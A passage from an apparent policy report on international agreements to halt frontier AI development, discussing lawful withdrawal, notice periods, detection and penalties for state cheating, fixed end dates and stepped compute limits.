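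Aarne and Petrie discuss using hardware to guarantee a balance of power or a state's sovereignty, which might make the winner's promises depend less on its goodwill. The hardware would have to withstand an attack by a state with AGI. RAND wants such arrangements in place while states can still use ordinary means to punish each other for undermining them.

### A lawful way out

A government that can't leave a halt legally may break it secretly. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that violations become more likely when an agreement gives states too little control over their own decisions. Opinions about AI may change quickly, so a government that signs willingly could want to leave a few years later.

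Open withdrawal gives other states a warning that cheating doesn't. Finke recommends a notice period of four months. In Gan's example, a follower that gave notice at month 24 and complied until the notice expired would catch up roughly nine months after giving notice. If it cheated at month 24, it could catch up in 5.7 months, and the leader might not know it had started.

However, a state that is leaving in order to win has little reason to do so legally. If it withdraws openly, its rival restarts and both end up in a race worth 1.0 in Gan's baseline. If it cheats and the rival's only response is to restart, the worst it can expect is the same race, and it may go undetected. To make open withdrawal at least as attractive, other states would have to punish cheating more severely than leaving. With a 90 per cent chance of detection, they would need to reduce the payoff of a state they caught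 from 1.0 to about 0.76, and with a 70 per cent chance, to about 0.06.

Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most instead describe how a single state may withdraw. Some require that state to explain what extraordinary events justify its decision, but other states may dispute the explanation. The United Nations, for instance, doesn't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate. States could have a similar dispute over an AI agreement if one left because of secret evidence that a rival was cheating.

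A fixed end date would be easier to verify, and a state that dislikes the halt might wait for that date instead of cheating. But developers who expected the halt to end could spend its last months buying chips, hiring researchers and planning large training runs. They would also know when to lobby governments against renewal. The race might then start faster than it would have without an agreement. To prevent this, the parties might have to restrict preparations as well as training, which would give inspectors more to check.

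Finke's preferred design starts with a fixed period of restraint. States would immediately create an organisation that later sets the conditions for relaxing the limits, and any state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Governments would raise the compute limit in steps instead of removing it all at once. If each step allowed only slightly larger training runs, a company that had prepared in secret would gain less when the limit was first raised. However, states might disagree with the organisation about whether AI had become safe enough, and those that had hoped to restart sooner could again be tempted to cheat.

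The length of the notice period also depends on how much computing power the agreement allows. Finke chose four months partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. A state that already had millions of lawful training chips, as it might under Plan A, could switch them to frontier training as soon as its notice expired, without building anything. Other states might then want a longer notice period or chips that stayed locked until it was over.
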